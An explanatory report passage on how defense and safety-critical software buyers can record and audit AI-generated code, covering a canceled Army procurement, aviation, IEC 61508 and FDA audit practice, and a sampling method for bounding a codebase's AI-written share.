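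The tools had to be suitable for tens of thousands of users, and one summary of the Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026) notice gives an upper figure of 100,000. The department wanted the option of running them on disconnected networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reported that officials asked for built-in mechanisms to credit AI-generated code. But the CDAO (2026) listing requires usage metrics and includes "AI attribution and traceability" only as a desired feature, so a vendor could have met every requirement without marking any code.

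The Army Contracting Command canceled the call on April 20, about six weeks after bids were due, without giving a reason. The call therefore shows what the department wanted but not whether its developers have such tools, though some may have them through other purchases. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advertises that the Army, the Navy and defense companies including Anduril and Palantir use its platform, but does not identify the software they write with it.

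### Whether a ban could work

Sandelin (2026) argued in the War on the Rocks magazine article *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* that defense ministries cannot enforce bans on AI-generated code. Sandelin works on AI at NATO's communications agency but wrote in a personal capacity. The article came out in March, more than five months before the instruction.

Model-written code has already entered defense systems through operating systems, libraries and vendors' own tools, and no country tracks the whole chain. Nobody can tell from a finished function whether a person or a model wrote it, so a record of origin works only if the tool makes it when generating the code. Banning AI pushes developers to use it secretly, because managers reward faster work, and the organization then can't log or review that use.

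The instruction largely avoids the last problem because it does not ban AI. But it does ban unapproved tools, and Black Duck's survey suggests that some developers will use them anyway. Paragraph (d) provides for monitoring only approved tools. Another part of the instruction requires software inventories that help detect unauthorized software, but these cover the department's networks, not the personal laptops of a supplier's engineers.

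Sandelin is right that finished code seldom reveals its origin, and detectors have not changed that. But the claim that there is "no signature" is too broad, since many agents sign their commits by default. The claim that no party in the supply chain keeps records when code is generated is also overstated. Agent Trace appeared two months before the article, and the Idaho team published its use of session logs two months after it. Such records remain rare, and the instruction requires only a list of models.

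That list is close to one of Sandelin's own recommendations, to demand tool-level records from suppliers. Sandelin accepts that these records will be imperfect but argues that they narrow the search if a model turns out to be compromised. Sandelin also recommends having one model check another's code. The instruction doesn't require this, and its record need not show which model did what, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether such a check happened.

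Paragraph (c) also matches Sandelin's advice to tell reviewers to look for security flaws. The article cites a study in which 30 professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known flaws and found 33% of them on average. It also reports that telling reviewers to focus on security improved detection eightfold. That improvement can't be relative to the 33%, since eight times 33% is more than 100%, so it probably comes from a different experiment with a much lower starting point. The advice takes little effort to follow, even if the benefit is less than eightfold.

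The instruction is weakest on third-party code. A project has to list its third-party components, but paragraph (f) does not clearly require it to find out which models their developers used. If the record covers only the supplier's own engineers, a missile program could have a complete list of models and still run agent-written code from a library whose developers were never asked whether they used AI.

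Sandelin also argues that nobody in the supply chain has an incentive to keep such records. The instruction could create that incentive if contracting officers put paragraph (f) into contracts and evaluators check the lists against invoices, commit trailers and tool logs. Without those checks, a supplier could leave a model off its list with little risk of being caught.

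## Auditing a codebase and bounding its AI share

A list of models, like the one the Department of War requires, does not show how much of a system those models wrote. Usually the supplier has good records for some of the code and none for the rest. These records are enough to calculate a range for the AI share, and a small random sample can narrow it. Regular safety audits do not produce an estimate because none of them is meant to determine who or what wrote each line.

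### What existing audits inspect

Aviation software goes through as many as four official reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement (SOI). The FAA (2003) defined them in an order that it has since replaced:

| Review | Timing | What reviewers inspect | Where a coding agent might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOI 1, planning | Most plans and standards are complete | Plans, coding standards, any tool qualification plans | The development plan, if it names the agent |
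| SOI 2, development | At least half of the requirements, design and code are complete | Those items, problem reports, the index of the development environment | The index, if it lists the agent |
| SOI 3, verification | At least half of the verification and test data are complete | Test procedures and results, coverage, tool qualification data | The tool data, if the supplier qualified the agent |
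| SOI 4, final certification | The final build is complete | Configuration index, problem reports, quality records, summary of the project | Nowhere new |

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of that text to make reviews more flexible, and the current order, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), no longer lists the four reviews. The number of reviews now depends on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience, and can be zero. But the industry still works with the four stages. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from a company that sells verification tools, describes the fourth as a check that all compliance evidence is complete and correct.

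Reviewers mainly sample. They pick a system requirement and follow it through the software requirements, design and code to the tests and their results. If the invented system consists of 5,000 functions of 40 lines each and the reviewers follow 50 at random, they have a 1% chance of picking the rate limiter. If they pick it, they find a requirement, a signed review, passing tests and full coverage, just as they would for a function an engineer typed. Some of this evidence normally stays at the supplier's site. According to Rapita Systems, applicants sometimes submit their verification results and sometimes only make them available, and they aren't expected to submit the test procedures.

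Reviewers can also interview people and ask how the team wrote the function. The FAA may delegate the review to a designee, an FAA-authorized engineer who may work for the supplier and so may already know which teams use agents.

Adopting a coding agent does little to increase FAA scrutiny of a project. The FAA order includes optional worksheets that rate a project on 25 criteria, for a maximum of 212 points. A Level A project gets medium FAA involvement above 130 points and high involvement below that. A project with much new technology scores 10 points fewer than one with none, but a modern development environment scores 3 points more than an older one. A Level A supplier with 170 points that moved from an older environment to coding agents would still have about 163, so its FAA involvement would stay at medium. Under a stricter rule in the 2003 order, an unusual tool that raised a policy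 question at Level A or B typically meant high involvement, but the 2018 worksheets omit that rule.

An applicant can propose another standard in place of DO-178C, and EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) gives 20 criteria for judging one. These criteria also concern the development process, and a note excludes AI and machine learning from their scope. The note seems to refer to learned functions on board the aircraft, so it doesn't settle how the authorities would judge a development process built around coding agents.

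A functional safety assessment under IEC 61508 is more likely to reveal the agent's involvement. The independent assessor examines the work of each project phase, can question the people involved, and recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. If the supplier kept the records that the standard requires for a class T3 tool, the rate limiter is listed among the items the agent generated; otherwise, it looks like any other function.

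The FDA dropped its old inspection technique for medical devices on February 2, 2026, according to its *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs* (2026) page. Investigators now follow the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), which divides a manufacturer's quality system into six areas: change control, design and development, management oversight, measurement and improvement, outsourcing and purchasing, and production and service.

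In a routine inspection of a maker with an acceptable history, the investigator has to examine at least one element in each area. A fuller inspection, used for makers with no inspection history and for high-risk devices before approval, covers seven elements under design and development. Software validation is one of the seven, so a routine inspection can meet the minimum without examining it.

Investigators choose records according to the risk to patients, using complaints, injury reports and the maker's own risk files. They would have little reason to look at the infusion pump's plunger function unless patients had received overdoses. For a device in premarket approval, they can cite a maker for failing to follow its design procedures, but they must refer doubts about the design itself to the FDA's review office.

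The FDA rarely inspects component makers outside the approval process for high-risk devices, so it would probably never visit the seller of a motor driver library. It also does not routinely inspect device makers in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, where one audit serves regulators in several countries, but it can still inspect them for cause.

### Evidence outside the code

An auditor who wants to find model-written code therefore has to look for other evidence, all of which can mislead.

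| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool licenses | What the company paid for, and since when | Personal accounts are missing, and an idle license looks the same as a busy one |
| Tool logs | Who used a tool, and when | The vendor may have deleted old logs, and engineers may have discarded the output before release |
| Date of first access | The earliest time a contributor could have used AI at work | Engineers may have started earlier at home, and contractors have their own dates |
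| Unusual commit volume | Periods and people to ask about | Imports, reformatting and deadlines also raise it |
| Author interviews | Pasted code and prompts that no system logged | People forget, or fear the consequences of an honest answer |
| Supplier declarations | That someone accepts responsibility for the answer | The signer may not know, or the wording may leave out tests and subcontractors |

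Commit volume is a weak signal of AI use, although it looks like the most objective item. In the open-source projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, commits without an AI signature rose 6%, from 2.50 million in 15 months of 2020–21 to 2.65 million in 15 months of 2025–26. Including signed agent commits, the total rose 13%. Agents can take over part of the work while a project's total commits grow only modestly. The median human commit also grew from 16 changed lines to 21, so a gradual rise in one engineer's output may follow the general trend. A jump from 500 lines a month to 5,000 is worth asking about, but importing a library would have the same effect.

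Interviews can also fail to establish where code came from. Horikawa and colleagues describe a proposed change to an open-source media player that touched 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent signature. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The evidence does not show who was right, and an auditor in the same position should record the origin as unresolved, because neither the size of a change nor the number of people who find it suspicious proves that AI wrote it.

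Account names are also unreliable. In a public dataset, 5.0% of the 6,618 pull requests labeled "human" contained an explicit agent identifier.

### A floor and a ceiling for the AI share

In the invented 200,000-line system, signed records attribute 24,000 lines to a model. The floor is therefore 24,000 / 200,000 = 12%.

The floor is only as accurate as the records. If they cover whole commits, engineers wrote some of the marked lines, like the 10 in the rate limiter. If engineers wrote a quarter of all the marked lines, as in that function, the true floor would be 9%.

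To set the ceiling, the auditor needs the earliest date any contributor had an AI tool. The supplier's inventory has a CLAUDE.md file from May 2025, but an engineer remembers using a chat assistant in the fall of 2024, so the cutoff is September 1, 2024. Nobody on the project could have used a model to write a line last changed before then. `git blame` shows that 70,000 lines have changed since the cutoff, so the ceiling is 35%. Reformatting can move old human-written lines into this group, which makes the ceiling higher than necessary but still valid.

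The ceiling can be too low when the codebase includes supplier code without dates. Suppose the project imported 12,000 lines of the motor driver library in March 2024. Git dates them to the import, six months before the cutoff, so they count as human-written. But the library's seller has allowed coding assistants since January 2024, and the cutoff reflects only the tools available to the project's own engineers. Unless the seller can date its changes, all 12,000 lines could be model-written, which raises the ceiling to 82,000 lines, or 41%.

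A library's import date rules out AI authorship with reasonable confidence only if it is earlier than June 2021, the inventory's lower bound. Even then, the date could be false, because Git lets whoever makes a commit set its date to anything. A library imported as a compiled file has no source lines to count, so the auditor should report it separately.

### Narrowing the range by sampling

Without the library, 70,000 − 24,000 = 46,000 lines are unmarked but recent enough to be model-written. The auditor numbers them, draws 60 at random and has someone trace each one. That person starts with the commit that introduced the line, then checks the old branch, the pull request and any session logs or chat exports, and asks the engineer. A detector can't replace this tracing because most of its flags on real commits are wrong.

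Suppose that none of the 60 lines proves to be model-written. This doesn't mean that there are none among the 46,000, for two reasons: the sample is small, and tracing can miss a model-written line. Let *p* be the share of the 46,000 lines that a model wrote, and *c* the catch rate, meaning the chance that tracing proves a model-written line to be one. Each random draw then produces a proven case with probability *p* × *c*, and the chance that *n* draws produce none is

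(1 − *pc*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *c*.

For 60 lines, 0.05^(1/60) is 0.9513, so the numerator is 0.0487. If tracing catches 70% of cases, *p* = 0.0487 / 0.7 = 7.0%, or about 3,200 of the unmarked lines. Adding the 24,000 marked lines gives an upper limit of 27,200 lines, or 13.6% of the system, which narrows the range from 12–35% to 12–13.6%.

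The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Tracing catches | Upper limit, unmarked lines | Upper limit, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% (2,240 lines) | 13.1% |
| 70% | 7.0% (3,200 lines) | 13.6% |
| 30% | 16.2% (7,470 lines) | 15.7% |
| 10% | 48.7% (22,400 lines) | 23.2% |

At 5%, a clean sample would lower the ceiling only from 35% to 34.4%. A supplier whose tracing catches 30% of cases would need about 142 clean lines to get the same limit as 60 clean lines at a 70% catch rate.

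The auditor can estimate the catch rate with a blind test. The auditor picks 50 lines that the records attribute to a model, hides the records, and asks the same people to trace the lines. If they prove that a model wrote 35 of them, the estimate is 70%, although with only 50 lines the true rate could be as low as about 58%.

Even a careful blind test probably overestimates the rate. The marked lines come from tools that kept records, while many of the unmarked ones may come from code completion or a personal chat account, which leave much less evidence. Leith's tool can trace a block of code through renamed files and session transcripts to the instruction that prompted it, but session logs are often sparse even where someone has set out to collect them. In SWE-chat, a dataset designed to link such transcripts to commits, half of the repositories have eight or fewer sessions, and 17.6% have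 only one. It is safer to calculate the limit at a 30% rate too and to report both results.

Another approach needs no catch rate. The auditor sorts the 60 lines into proven human, proven model and unresolved, and counts every unresolved line as model-written. If 40 are proven human and 20 are unresolved, the upper limit is about 45% of the unmarked lines, or 22% of the system. However, human authorship is hard to prove. An identical line in a prototype from before the cutoff would be good evidence, but most lines will have no comparable evidence. If all 60 are unresolved, the ceiling stays at 35%.

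If tracing proves that one of the 60 lines is model-written, the upper limit at a 70% catch rate rises to about 11% of the unmarked lines and 14.5% of the system. The auditor has to accept that result, because drawing new samples until one has no proven model-written lines would make the 95% confidence level meaningless.

The lines also have to be separate random draws. Models tend to write whole functions, so 60 lines from two functions count as little more than two draws, and two clean draws at a 70% catch rate don't rule out any AI share. The auditor should choose the lines, since a supplier would naturally offer code it can explain.

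The project has no history for the motor driver library's 12,000 lines, so nobody can trace them. Counting them all as AI-generated raises the upper limit from 13.6% to 19.6%. In this example, one undated component widens the range more than all the uncertainty in the sample.

### Why a bound on share does not limit the risk

The AI share of lines doesn't show how critical the AI-written code is. The rate limiter adds almost nothing to the share but is Level A code, while a model could write the entire maintenance log without endangering anyone. The line count also leaves out tests and requirements written by a model.

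Auditors should therefore calculate the range for each assurance level. If the supplier has kept software of different levels properly separated, the invented system might divide like this:

| Level | Lines | Marked as model-written | Unmarked, changed since cutoff | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2.5% to 17.5% |
| B | 30,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 10% to 36.7% |
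| C | 80,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| D | 50,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20% to 44% |

Any single figure that combines these shares depends on how the levels are weighted. The FAA's limit on failures becomes 100 times stricter with each step from Level D to Level A, so weighting by that limit makes one Level A line count as much as a million Level D lines. The marked share then falls from 12% to 2.6%, almost exactly the Level A figure. Weighting by the number of DO-178C objectives gives 10.4%. No standard prescribes either scale. Weights are more useful for deciding where to focus the tracing effort.

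The 60-line sample is a poor guide to Level A, because only about eight of its lines would come from there. If all eight are clean and the catch rate is 70%, up to 45% of the 6,000 unmarked Level A lines, or about 2,700, could still be model-written. If 60 lines drawn from Level A alone were all clean, that limit would fall to about 420 lines, or 3.5% of all Level A code.

For the most critical code, it may be easier to treat all 6,000 unmarked lines (about 150 functions of 40 lines) as model-written than to trace their origin. The supplier could then have someone who has not seen the code write new tests from the requirements. This would cost far more than tracing 60 lines, but it would reduce the risk even if every attribution record were wrong.

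### Questions for audits and contracts

An auditor can ask these questions under existing rules, but may not be able to require an answer. In FAA reviews, a "finding" is a failure to show compliance with a DO-178C objective, while an "observation" is a possible improvement that the applicant need not make before approval. No objective requires an attribution record, so a missing record is at most an observation. A buyer who wants the records has to require them in the contract.

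| Question or contract term | What it improves |
|---|---|
| When did each contributor, including contractors, first have an AI tool, on a company or a personal account? | The ceiling |
| For each bought component, when did its developers first have AI tools, and what have they changed since? | The ceiling for supplier code |
| Will the supplier provide the full Git history, including unmerged branches, or allow inspection on site? | The catch rate |
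| How long does each tool keep session logs, and does the supplier archive them? | The catch rate |
| Will the supplier trace any 60 lines that the buyer picks, within 20 working days? | The upper limit |
| Who or what wrote the tests for each Level A function, and had that author seen the code? | The estimate of risk |
| Did anyone use a model for a review or a safety analysis? | The estimate of risk, and the list of tools that need qualification |
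| Do the same terms bind the supplier's own suppliers? | All of these |

The best time for the tracing exercise is during development, while the logs still exist and the engineers remember what they did. In an older proposed memorandum on aviation software, EASA expected applicants to run their own reviews, equivalent to the official ones, and usually asked for the reports. A manufacturer could ask its supplier to add the 60-line sample to the review at SOI 2, when about half of the code exists. If the catch rate is 30%, the supplier can still improve its records for the rest of the code.

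Evidence can be accidentally deleted between the notice of an audit and the visit. Under the 2003 procedure, the FAA notified an applicant in writing at least four weeks before a visit, and a tool that deletes its session logs after 30 days could delete some of them in that time. The notification letter should ask the supplier to suspend deletion, and the auditor should not reveal which lines are in the sample until the supplier confirms that deletion is suspended.

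The contract also has to specify what happens when a record is missing. Bhave and colleagues reject any change that lacks one, and a buyer could do the same for new Level A and B functions. That rule would be unworkable for older code, because an honest supplier will often have to answer "unknown". The buyer can accept that answer without a penalty, provided that unknown lines count toward the ceiling and get the same checks as model-written ones. A supplier could still save money by labeling unknown lines human-written, so the buyer needs the right to pick lines and have them traced.
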